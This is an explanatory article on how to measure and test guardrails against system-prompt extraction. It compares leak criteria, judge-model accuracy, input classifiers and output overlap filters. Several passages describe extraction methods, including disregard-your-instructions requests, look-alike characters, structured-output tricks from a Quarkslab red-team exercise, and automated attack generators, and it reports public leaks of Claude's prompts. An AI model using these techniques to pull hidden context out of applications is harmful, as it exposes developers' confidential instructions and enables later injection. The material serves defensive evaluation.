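# Testing guardrails against system prompt extraction

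## System prompts, guardrails and the reasons for testing them

A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a developer gives a large language model before the user's first message. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on a general-purpose model uses the system prompt to set the model's role, the requests it should refuse and the tools it may call. Some users make extraction attempts, sending one or more messages meant to make the application reveal its system prompt. Many developers try to stop them with a guardrail, a set of filters around the model that can block, alter or flag a message or a reply. Testing a guardrail against extraction means sending it extraction attempts, counting the ones that succeed, and changing the filters accordingly.

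### What a system prompt contains and why a model can repeat it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of its system prompts. *System Prompts*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that the claude.ai website and mobile apps use a system prompt to supply facts such as the current date and to encourage habits such as formatting code in a standard way. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026) compared the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with the one before it. The additions included bans on reproducing song lyrics and drawing known cartoon characters, an instruction to avoid the word "genuinely", and the addresses of three websites about reducing the harm of drugs.

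System prompts for business applications often hold more sensitive material. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives examples in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*: database credentials, a bank's daily transaction limit, and a note on what an administrator account may change. Most prompts for applications with tools also describe each tool's purpose and inputs.

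The model can repeat all this because the system prompt is part of the text it works from. A language model writes a reply by continuing a single run of text, which begins with the system prompt, followed by the user's message. Markers separate the developer's part from the user's, and training makes the model give the developer's part more weight, but the prompt can't be hidden from the model, which has to process it in order to follow it. Repeating the prompt is therefore no harder for the model than repeating a paragraph the user has just pasted in. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo as saying that "instructions and data share one channel, the context window", which is the whole text the model processes at once. Soroko was explaining a different attack, prompt injection, but the same design makes extraction possible.

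### The path of one message

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant, in a roundabout way, for its instructions. The application first runs the message through an input check, which may be a list of text patterns or a small classifier trained to recognise such requests. If the check flags the message, the application can return a stock refusal without sending the message to the model. Otherwise, it sends the model the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message.

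The system prompt often includes a line that forbids the model to disclose it, so the model may decline a request to reveal it. Whatever the model writes goes through an output check before it reaches the customer. This check can compare the draft with the system prompt and hold the draft back if too much of it matches. Some applications also check all the messages in a conversation together, called a session check, because a user can spread an attempt over several harmless-looking questions. A bypass is an attempt that ends in a leak while every check is running.

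The first guardrail developers add is a line in the prompt telling the model not to reveal it, and this is probably the weakest. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues, from an engineer's judgement rather than measurement, that such lines do not stop a determined extractor, make the model treat innocent requests as suspicious, and signal to attackers that the prompt is worth extracting. OWASP similarly says that training a model not to reveal its prompt does not guarantee that it never will, and prefers an independent system that inspects the output.

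### Extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse these three, and the attacker's aim distinguishes them better than OWASP's definition of prompt injection does. That definition covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, so a successful extraction would usually count as an injection too.

In prompt injection, the attacker wants the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. These instructions may be in a web page or e-mail that the model processes for someone else, and the goal may be to move money or delete files. In jailbreaking, the attacker wants the model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. A jailbroken model can give a dangerous answer without disclosing any of its system prompt. In extraction, the attacker wants to read that prompt, which the developer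 wrote. A curious user can get it just by asking if the model has no instruction to keep the prompt confidential.

Developers and attackers both treat jailbreaking and prompt extraction as distinct problems. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to developer documentation, lists separate guides for Claude on mitigating jailbreaks and on reducing prompt leaks. According to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as the model's full system prompt within about a day of Anthropic releasing it in June 2026, and followed with a jailbreak the day after.

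An attacker can also use these attacks in sequence. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a system prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to bypass those prohibitions and run code on the system. A good score against jailbreaks does not show that a guardrail will stop extraction, because a filter trained to detect dangerous subjects may not flag a polite request to summarise the conversation so far.

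### Recall and false positive rate

Two rates describe how well a single check sorts messages. Recall is the share of extraction attempts that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary messages that it wrongly flags. Suppose a tester sends 200 extraction attempts and 10,000 ordinary messages through an input check, with these invented results:

| | Check flags it | Check lets it pass | Total |
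|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Ordinary messages | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 170 out of 200, or 85%, and the false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Neither number means much alone, since a check that flags every message has perfect recall but is useless.

Recall also differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a leak. If the input check misses 30 of 200 attempts, the model might decline 24 of those, and the output check might block four of the remaining six replies. Two leaks in 200 attempts is an attack success rate of 1%. A guardrail can therefore have a mediocre input check and still seldom leak, so a vendor who quotes a single percentage should say whether it is recall or the attack success rate.

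False positives are a real drawback of guardrails, and companies knowingly accept them. *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to its agent for office work, describes safeguards that hand flagged requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and inform the user. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively and concedes that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They are meant to prevent misuse of the model, not to hide a prompt, but anyone who sets the threshold of an extraction filter must also weigh missed attacks against false positives.

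### Whether a prompt needs protecting

OWASP says in its 2025 entry that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. If a leaked prompt exposes a password, the mistake was storing it there. Similarly, a bank should enforce a $5,000 daily transaction limit in its own systems rather than in the prompt, because a customer may be able to talk the assistant past it. Keeping the prompt secret would not work for long anyway, because users can work out many of an application's rules by watching what it refuses. OWASP therefore wants developers to move credentials and permissions into systems that the model cannot reach, and it does not consider disclosure of the remaining text to be the real risk.

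Others want to protect the prompt's text. F5's *Module 7*, a training page from a company that sells application security, compares losing a system prompt to disclosing sensitive source code. OWASP's argument is about security, so it does not really answer this comparison, which also concerns property. A prompt that took a team months to tune may be worth something to a competitor even if it contains nothing dangerous.

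The other objection is that a leak helps with later attacks. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the network company Akamai, Gal Meiri (2026) says that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, tool descriptions and guardrail limits before they try an exploit, so defenders should detect the probing early. Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications, so it has an interest in the claim. But OWASP also accepts that a leak can help a later attack, since it describes a scenario in which an attacker extracts the system prompt and then uses prompt injection.

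OWASP and Meiri disagree less than they seem to, because they have different applications in mind. OWASP describes how an application should work, with a prompt that hides nothing an attacker could exploit, while Meiri is worried about applications as developers actually build them. A leak does little harm in the first kind but could do a great deal in the second, and a developer may not know which kind they have.

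That uncertainty is a reason to test even if OWASP is entirely right. An extraction test can turn up secrets that should never have been in the prompt. Developers should read their own prompts, but an application often assembles the final text during use from a template, tool descriptions and passages fetched from a database, so no one may have read the result. A test also shows whether a claimed protection exists. If a supplier promises that its assistant will not reveal its instructions, someone has to check by trying to extract them. Developers who install the independent output inspection that OWASP recommends also need to find out whether it works.

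The scope of such a test grew in 2026. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on 3 August and said in its September announcement (OWASP, 2026) that it had checked its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which, according to the security company Invicti, covers any hidden operational context and not only the system prompt. The renamed entry is eighth in the ranking SC Media reports, one place lower than before, although Meiri counts it among the risks that have become more prominent. According to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, by the training company SecureFlag, hidden context usually includes the system prompt, other developer instructions, retrieved policy or knowledge-base text, and descriptions of the tools a model can call. A tester who looks only for sentences from the system prompt can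 miss leaks of the other material.

### The Claude Fable 5.2 prompt

The largest recent case shows that rules of conduct can be a small part of an application's hidden text. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Pliny had posted the model's complete system prompt and tool definitions a little over two hours after the launch. The text ran to 953,659 characters. About 196,000 were rules on behaviour, memory and safety, some 330,000 described 128 tools, and another 428,000 made up 44 instruction manuals for particular tasks, such as booking a restaurant by telephone or filing an expense claim. Anthropic published its own version of the prompt on launch day, at 31,881 characters.

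The prompt Anthropic published and the posted text probably belong to different products. This weakens the conclusion, which 新智元 more or less draws, that Anthropic disclosed 3% of the prompt and concealed the rest. Anthropic describes the prompts it publishes as the "core" ones for claude.ai and the mobile apps, and Willison notes that it does not publish those for Cowork or for Claude Code, its programming agent. 新智元 reports that Pliny got the posted text out of Claude Code, though there is some doubt about this because the text mentions telephone bookings and repeat prescriptions, which are odd things to find in a programming tool. The posted text is about thirty times as long as the published one, but only about six times as long if the comparison is limited to rules of conduct.

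Some of that gap would remain within a single product. The published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model described its rules and attributed them to blocks of text that the application adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on.

Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed the posted text. Neither 新智元 nor Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) mentions any confirmation, though Mowshowitz links to Pliny's post and gives its length as 950,000 characters. Overlap with the official version would not prove the text genuine. Pliny had also posted a prompt for Fable 5.1 that ran to about 275,000 characters, while the published version has roughly 27,000. 新智元's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) presented a ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog as one of the secrets that leak exposed,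 but Willison found the rule in the prompt on Anthropic's website. Such a match is consistent with a genuine extraction, but anyone could have copied the passage, and the unpublished nine tenths remain unchecked.

A model's account of its own instructions is also weak evidence. A model can invent plausible instructions when a user presses it for them, and it can be wrong about what it has received. 新智元 reports that shortly after the Fable 5.2 posting, Pliny put a remark about turtles into a hidden tag that accompanies each message on the Claude website. Claude answered twice that the messages had arrived blank, but when Pliny asked it to guess an animal he liked, it answered "turtle".

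Unlike Pliny's readers, developers who test their own applications have the original text and can compare every reply with it. They still have to decide how close a reply must come to the original before it counts as a leak.

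## What counts as a leak

A leak is a reply that discloses protected content from the system prompt. To count leaks across thousands of replies, testers need a criterion for "discloses", and researchers use at least seven. In one experiment, the success rate for the same recovered texts was 47% under one criterion and 88% under another.

### Matching the words

The strictest criterion is exact match, which *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a reply identical to the system prompt. A reply that opens with "Sure, here are my instructions" therefore fails, even if the entire prompt follows. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) avoids this problem by counting an extraction as successful if every sentence of the prompt appears unchanged somewhere in the recovered text.

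A substring match checks whether the reply contains an exact piece of the prompt, so it misses paraphrases. Testers can make the piece as short as they like. If any five consecutive words count, the test will find a single copied rule, but it will also flag stock phrases such as "you are a helpful assistant".

A single changed capital letter can make leaked text fail the sentence test, so Zhang and colleagues added a looser criterion based on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the prompt gives ROUGE-L recall, roughly the fraction of the prompt that came out. (The recall of a check is a different quantity, a share of attempts.) Zhang and colleagues counted a ROUGE-L recall of 90% or more as a success. Averaged over three collections of prompts, their attack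 on GPT-3.5 succeeded 46.7% of the time by exact match and 87.5% by ROUGE-L recall. For a small Llama 2 model on one collection, the figures were 14.4% and 76.5%. These models are old, but the gap between the two success rates for each model comes entirely from the criteria.

ROUGE-L recall doesn't account for the rest of the reply, so a very long reply can match many of a short prompt's words by chance. ROUGE-L precision divides the overlap by the length of the reply instead. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) uses the smaller of the two scores, which makes sense when the attacker has to produce one fixed string and nothing else. The smaller score suits a leak test less well, because a complete copy of the prompt inside a long reply would score low.

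### The calendar example

Word overlap also doesn't measure meaning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* with a one-sentence prompt that tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and generate a summary of scheduled events. They compare two recovered versions. One repeats the sentence almost word for word but reverses its meaning by saying the agent must *refuse* to do each of these things, and it scores 84 on ROUGE-L. The other is a short outline in tags that preserves the meaning, with the agent retrieving future appointments from the calendar and producing an overview, but it scores 27.

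The original has 22 words if "user's" counts as two, and the reversed version has 28. They share 21 words in the same order, all of the original except "should". The F-score, which combines recall and precision, is therefore 2 × 21 / (22 + 28) = 0.84. Recall alone is higher, at 21 out of 22, or 95%, so the reversed version would pass the 90% threshold for a successful extraction. BERTScore, which compares words by learned representations of their meaning, also wrongly rates the reversed version above the outline, at 96.7 to 86.5.

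Li and colleagues conclude that such scores can mislead, which is clearly right for an attacker who wants a working copy. But the reversed sentence almost certainly came from the prompt, and it reveals what the prompt is about even though it gets the instruction backwards. A defender would probably want to count both versions as leaks, and for that purpose the low score for the outline is the more serious error.

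### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity is meant to catch rewording. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester then treats the lists as vectors and measures how closely their directions match, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction. Paraphrases score high, and so do translations if the embedding model handles both languages.

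Unrelated prompts for similar products can also score high on similarity in meaning. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. The prompts for two coding agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 against each other despite sharing almost no wording, and the prompts for Meta AI and ChatGPT-5.5 scored 0.868. An invented prompt for a coding agent could therefore probably score about 0.9 against the real one.

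Li and colleagues report a similar problem with a stock-control bot. A nearly complete reconstruction of its prompt scored 85.2. A refusal in the bot's usual report form, with "N/A" in two of the four fields, scored 82.9. The refusal disclosed the form's layout but none of the rules for reordering stock.

Another way to compare meanings is to use a judge model, a language model that reads the reply, usually alongside the true prompt, and gives a verdict or a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested defences with both a judge model and embedding similarity, with lower scores meaning less leakage. On one Llama 2 model, a defence called random insertion scored 5.37 out of 10 with the judge and 0.69 on embedding similarity. Another, which repeats the beginning of the prompt, scored 5.66 and 0.64.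 The differences are small, but the two measures rank the defences in opposite order.

### Fidelity, functionality and adversarial utility

Li and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of a successful extraction. Fidelity is how closely the recovered prompt matches the original. Functionality is how similarly a model answers the same ordinary questions under the two prompts. Adversarial utility is how much the recovered prompt helps a later attack.

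They add a new score for fidelity, structural keyword matching. A language model lists the names, roles, specialist terms, tools and tool parameters in the true prompt, leaving out generic verbs and words about style. The score is the share of these keywords that appear in the recovered text. For the stock-control bot, the good reconstruction scored 100 and the refusal about 43, whereas their embedding similarity scores had been nearly the same.

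Keyword scores would probably not fix the problem in the calendar example, though Li and colleagues don't report any for it. The reversed sentence still contains "calendar" and "upcoming meetings", because adding "refuse" to a rule doesn't change the words for its subject. The faithful outline uses "future appointments" instead and might score lower as a result.

The formula for adversarial utility is a subtraction:

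Adversarial utility = ASR with the recovered prompt − ASR without it

ASR here is the success rate of the later attack, not of the extraction. In the chatbot experiment, that attack was a prompt injection meant to make the model print a set phrase. It worked 13.33% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.67% of the time with one that ExtraHerO had extracted, a utility of 63.34 percentage points. With prompts from the weakest extraction method, it worked 40.67% of the time, a gain of 27.34 points. The paper's text gives this gain as 6.67%, which does not match its results.

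It is hard to know how much of this gain comes from the prompts, because Li and colleagues also worded the injection differently in the two conditions. The weakest method's texts contained only 0.34% of the structural keywords on average, yet the injection's success rate tripled when those texts were added. A fairer baseline would keep the wording fixed and paste in an unrelated prompt. Still, adversarial utility addresses whether a leak makes the application easier to attack, which the similarity scores do not.

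### Functional equivalence

Two prompts are functionally equivalent if they make a model behave in much the same way. Functional equivalence is what matters to a competitor who wants to copy a product. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) calls exact extraction "an overkill" for that purpose, and its experiments include asking GPT-4o whether two prompts were likely to produce similar outputs.

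Running both prompts and comparing the replies is more direct, but most prompts lead to similar answers to a factual question. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by measuring how close a suspected copy's replies were to the original's, then subtracting the score of an unrelated prompt from the same field. When the copy and the original ran on the same model, a random query for the copy scored higher than one for an unrelated prompt about 88% of the time (chance would be 50%). Across different models, this fell to about 73%. On a task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the figure from 98% to 55%, so a failed match is weak evidence that nobody has copied the prompt.

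The behaviour a tester sees also depends on the questions they ask. Two prompts that differ only in a rule about refunds will look equivalent until someone asks for a refund. In Li and colleagues' tests on agents that operate phones and computers, most rival methods recovered prompts that produced similar text but seldom the same actions.

### Planted secrets

A planted secret is a unique string that the developer puts in the system prompt for the test. If the string is long and random, the model almost certainly won't produce it by chance. Its appearance in a reply therefore proves a leak, as long as the developer has made sure that the model could not have got it from anywhere else, such as the tester's own message.

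The search should allow for formatting changes, because a model may add spaces or punctuation. *PrivDrift* (2026) studies whether models repeat private details from earlier in a conversation. It standardises both the secret and the reply before comparing them, then uses a judge model to look for partial or paraphrased disclosure.

If a secret string planted in the system prompt appears in the output, the prompt has certainly leaked. The string's absence proves very little, because a model can recite every rule and leave out the odd-looking string at the end, and an attempt that asks only about refunds might never elicit it. Putting a different string in each part of the prompt helps to locate copied passages but doesn't help to detect paraphrases.

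### One reply under five criteria

Suppose a bank's system prompt reads: "You are Ada, the assistant of Northgate Bank. Refund a late fee only if the customer asks twice. Refer every complaint to the branch manager. Internal reference: kestrel4471." An extraction attempt produces this reply: "I'm Ada, and I work for Northgate Bank. I can refund a late fee, but only on a second request. Any complaint goes to the branch manager."

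Suppose also that this is one of 100 invented attempts and that the judge model makes no mistakes. Five attempts produced perfect copies, seven produced copies with one or two words changed but the planted string intact, eight produced paraphrases like this one, and the other 80 produced refusals.

| Criterion | Result for the reply above | Leak? | Leaks in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of every sentence | No sentence matches | No | 5 |
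| Substring of five words | Longest shared run is four words | No | 12 |
| ROUGE-L recall of at least 90% | 13 of 28 words, or 46% | No | 12 |
| Planted secret | String is absent | No | 12 |
| Judge model, any rule disclosed | Both rules disclosed | Yes | 20 |

The attack success rate is 5%, 12% or 20%, depending on the criterion. Only the judge model counts the reply that would teach a customer how to get a refund, which is presumably what the bank most wants to hide.

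### Partial leaks and other hard cases

If a prompt has forty rules of similar length and the model reveals one of them verbatim, ROUGE-L recall is about 2.5%, far below any usual threshold, whether that rule contains a greeting or a password.

*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) divides the hidden text into task instructions and reference documents, and records whether each reply leaked both, one or neither. In the first turn of the attack, GPT-3.5 leaked something in 227 of 800 runs (28.4%), but in 225 of those it leaked only documents. Counting only leaked instructions would give a rate of 0.25%.

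*AgentCIScope* (2026), a test of whether agents disclose private information, scores each protected item separately and counts a task as a leak if any item gets out. There is a good argument for scoring system prompt leaks the same way, because a list of disclosed items shows whether a greeting or a password leaked, which a percentage of words does not. The developer has to list the protected items before the test, and may find it hard to decide what to include.

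In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) doubt that comparing texts can measure partial leakage well. They instead test whether a reply looks like one the model would give if it had never received the prompt. This can detect subtle leaks, but any prompt that works will affect the replies. As they point out, only withholding the prompt from the model would give perfect privacy, so the developer still has to choose how much the prompt may influence the replies.

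A translated prompt is a leak, even if it shares hardly any words with the original. Zhang and colleagues recovered what appeared to be Bing Chat's prompt in Japanese and translated it back into English. Testers who rely on word matching need to translate every foreign-language reply back before scoring it.

Correct guesses are harder to classify. A customer may notice that refunds always arrive on the second request and work out the rule. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that several people share, does not count a user's own guess as a leak unless the assistant confirms, reveals or reconstructs the information. This seems right for a guardrail test, since a guardrail cannot stop users from guessing. Under this definition, a bare "yes" can be a leak, and a judge model will miss it unless it is given the question as well as the reply.

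An attacker can also guess the prompt systematically. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* trains a model to reconstruct system prompts from an application's outputs. Each reply might be harmless by GateMem's rule, yet the reconstruction might be good enough to clone the product. Developers should report these reconstructions separately from leaks, because blocking replies that quote the prompt will not prevent them.

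An invented prompt is not a leak, however well it scores on embedding similarity.

### What the defender can check

Outsiders can't compare extracted text with the original prompt, so they usually check whether repeated attempts produce the same text. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six platforms and found that over 80% leaked. Where they could, they asked the developer to confirm the text. Otherwise, they required at least seven of ten attempts to give the same content, and two researchers then had to agree that it was a leak.

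Agreement between extractions is reasonable evidence that they are genuine. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate from this agreement whether an extraction was genuine, and checked its estimates against prompts they knew. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time for all but one of the models they examined in detail. But a model under test can also repeat the same invented prompt, especially if the application's public description suggests what the prompt should contain.

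Even a published prompt may not show whether an extracted text is accurate. When Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3's prompt through several languages, the result consistently lacked three sentences from the version an Anthropic employee had posted and included one extra. They thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime, but had no way to check. Patsakis and colleagues compared five leaked Claude prompts with the official ones. Four contained between 76% and 94% of the official text's five-word sequences, and the fifth contained 38%. That comparison cannot verify the roughly 17,000 words that a typical leaked file contains beyond the official text.

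Developers can answer these questions if they keep the exact text the model received on each attempt, including the tool descriptions and retrieved passages. They can also repeat an attempt with one rule removed from the prompt. If the model still states the rule, it probably did not get the rule from the prompt.

### Checking a judge model

Judge models can handle paraphrases, translations and confirmations, but they make mistakes, so testers need to check them. The usual method is to have people label a sample of replies as leaks or clean, then compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. The comparison gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of real leaks it identifies, and its specificity, the share of clean replies it passes.

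Simple percent agreement can overstate how well a judge detects leaks. If 2% of replies leak, a judge that never reports a leak agrees with people 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Published results on judge accuracy vary widely. AgentCIScope's judge agreed with human labels on 95.5% of 157 protected items, with a kappa of 0.887. The paper attributes this largely to clear definitions and to requiring the judge to point to the leaked content. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up stored memories where they don't belong. Its judge found 85% of the problem cases in a sample of 52, but about a third of its flags were wrong. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents, 38 of the judge's 43 errors were missed leaks, so the paper treats its leak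 rates as a lower bound.

None of those studies was about system prompts, but Agarwal and colleagues checked a judge on prompt extraction, using 200 replies they had labelled by hand. On first-turn replies, ROUGE-L recall found every leak and GPT-4 found 81% of them, but each was right about only 64% of the replies it flagged. The attacks mostly asked for copies of the prompt, which favoured word matching like ROUGE-L, and newer judges may do better than GPT-4.

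Once testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

True rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of replies. The corrected leak rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%. More than half the flags are false alarms, because clean replies are much more common than leaks. The accuracy of the correction depends on the labelled sample, and small samples leave wide margins of error. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate judge, it takes about 200 labelled replies to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

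Error rates can also differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates to compare two models can make the worse one look better. Testers who compare an old guardrail with a new one should therefore label replies from both.

People disagree about what counts as a leak, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that comparing a judge only with people's pooled label can hide this. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), leading models disagreed substantially when judging privacy leaks, but agreed more once they saw how people had labelled other responses to the same prompt. Testers can decide in advance whether borderline replies, such as a bare "yes" to a correct guess, count as leaks, and put labelled examples in the judge's instructions.

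## What each kind of check can see

The text a check receives limits what it can detect. An input check has only the user's message, an output check has the reply and usually the system prompt, and a session check has the earlier messages of the conversation. An input check therefore can't detect whether the model disclosed anything, however well designed it is.

### Text patterns on the input

The simplest input check is a list of phrases and regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow some variation in wording. It blocks any message that matches an entry, and the developer can see which entry matched.

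Such lists miss most extraction attempts. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) built a document assistant on GPT-3.5 and collected 11,000 attempts that had made it leak its system prompt, 1,000 in each of 11 classes. Some asked for the prompt directly. Others told the model to disregard its instructions, told it to begin its reply with a compliant phrase, added long runs of repeated characters, or swapped letters for look-alike symbols. Several classes combined these techniques. Gakh and Bahsi then ran the attempts, along with 1,000 ordinary messages, through LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, three open-source guardrail tools.

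Vigil's patterns caught 24.8% of the attempts. Gakh and Bahsi had expected 27.3%, because the patterns mainly target messages that tell the model to disregard its instructions, and only three of the 11 classes did so in normal spelling. The result was lower because the list lacked one synonym. Rebuff's list, which also scores partial matches, caught 33% and missed the same synonym. Neither list flagged any ordinary messages.

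Adding the synonym would close that gap, but there are always more ways to phrase a request than a developer can list. Some attempts also contain no wording that a developer could safely block. For example, a pattern that blocked requests to summarise the conversation so far would stop one kind of extraction attempt, but it would also block every customer who wanted a summary.

Vigil and Rebuff can also search by meaning. They store embeddings of known attacks and flag any message whose embedding is close enough to one of them. With suitable thresholds, this search caught 86% of the attempts for Vigil and 88% for Rebuff, with false positive rates of 1% or less. Detection still depends on which attacks are in the store. Rebuff flagged only 72% of the direct requests written in look-alike symbols, but 99.7% after the researchers added such examples to the store.

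### Trained input classifiers

A trained classifier learns to separate attacks from ordinary messages using labelled examples of both. It gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and the check blocks messages that score above a cut-off. LLM Guard and Vigil use the same small classifier, made by the security company Protect AI, with different cut-offs. In Gakh and Bahsi's tests, the cut-off mattered a good deal:

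| Input check | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns (Vigil) | 24.8% | 0% |
| Text patterns (Rebuff) | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity to stored attacks (Rebuff) | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Trained classifier, cut-off 0.92 (LLM Guard) | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Trained classifier, cut-off 0.98 (Vigil) | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Trained classifier, cut-off 0.999 (Vigil) | 96.8% | 1.4% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.92 to 0.999 removed almost 90% of the false alarms and lowered recall by three percentage points. Actual performance is probably worse than these results suggest, because the researchers chose the 0.999 cut-off using the same messages they then scored, and with 1,000 attempts in each class, many must have been close variants of one another.

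LLM Guard did much worse on attempts from other sources. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested it and PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks, against four published attack methods. One was the set of handwritten and paraphrased requests from Zhang and colleagues. Of the others, PromptFuzz mutates old attempts into new ones, PLeak optimises an attempt's wording against a substitute model, and LeakAgent uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attempts.

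PromptGuard's recall was between 91% and 97% on the first two methods, but about 57% on PLeak and 35% on LeakAgent. LLM Guard's recall fell less, from at least 92% on the first two to about 78% on PLeak and 72% on LeakAgent. PromptGuard also flagged between 3% and 13% of ordinary messages, depending on their source.

Nayan and colleagues attribute these failures to both tools judging each message separately. That may be part of the reason, but unfamiliar wording could also explain much of it. They ran both classifiers as released, without training them on extraction attempts, and LeakAgent's machine-written messages may not look much like the attacks the classifiers had learned from. LLM Guard caught 99.9% of one research team's attempts and 72% of another's, so a recall figure means little without a description of the attempts used to measure it.

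More training would not help with a message that is harmless in itself. The invented bank assistant from the previous section has a hidden rule to refund a late fee only if the customer asks twice. A customer who has just been turned down might write, "What happens if I ask again?" An honest answer would disclose the rule. The message looks like any other customer's question, and a classifier without the system prompt can't detect that this bank needs to keep the answer secret.

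A check on the user's message also cannot catch instructions that reach the model another way, such as in a document the application retrieves. The developer would have to run the check on that material too.

### The Quarkslab engagement

In November 2026, the security company Quarkslab described a red team exercise, a simulated attack that a customer had agreed to, against a support assistant in pre-production (El Yadini, 2026, *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*). The assistant, whose guardrail was an instruction in its system prompt, refused every question about itself but still disclosed a great deal.

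In the first 129 attempts, the testers tried to make the assistant talk about itself. They disguised their wording, adopted roles, attached questions about the system to genuine support queries and supplied fake debugging output, but none of this worked. They then asked the assistant to give its answers in a different output format instead. Attempt 130 failed, but attempt 131 got something back.

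In more than 200 attempts, the testers obtained the structure of the system and its component agents, the tools it called and the arguments it passed to them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. They never obtained the system prompt, so a test that searched the replies only for text from it would have reported no leaks. Most of this material would fall under OWASP's newer heading of Hidden Context Exposure.

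El Yadini argues that a guardrail written in the system prompt "reads the question, not the answer". The assistant had learned to refuse questions about itself, but a question about an insurance claim doesn't count as one, even if the customer asks for the answer in an odd format. El Yadini therefore concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) justifies its output check similarly, arguing that an attack that gets past the earlier layers achieves nothing unless the content appears in the reply.

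The argument for checking outputs is sound, but "only" is too strong. Some of the leaked material, such as the safety classifier's verdicts, probably didn't need to be in the model's context, and removing it would also have kept it from leaking. The evidence also comes from one customer's system. El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a simplified copy, built around a fictional health insurer and GPT-4.1 mini, and notes that this shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeded on the original.

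But other models have the same weakness. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested seven models with 46 system prompts that none of them would disclose when asked directly. Extraction succeeded more than 70% of the time with some structured output formats.

### Overlap filters on the output

An overlap filter blocks a reply if it shares *n* consecutive words with the system prompt. Call the words of the prompt p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and those of the reply r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The filter blocks the reply if there are positions *i* and *j* for which

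pᵢ = rⱼ, pᵢ₊₁ = rⱼ₊₁, …, pᵢ₊ₙ₋₁ = rⱼ₊ₙ₋₁

The request plays no part in this condition, so clever wording alone can't get a copied passage through.

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind in 2023. It set *n* to five and replaced any matching reply with an empty one. The filter reduced the success rate of their standard attack, which asked for a copy of the prompt, to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model.

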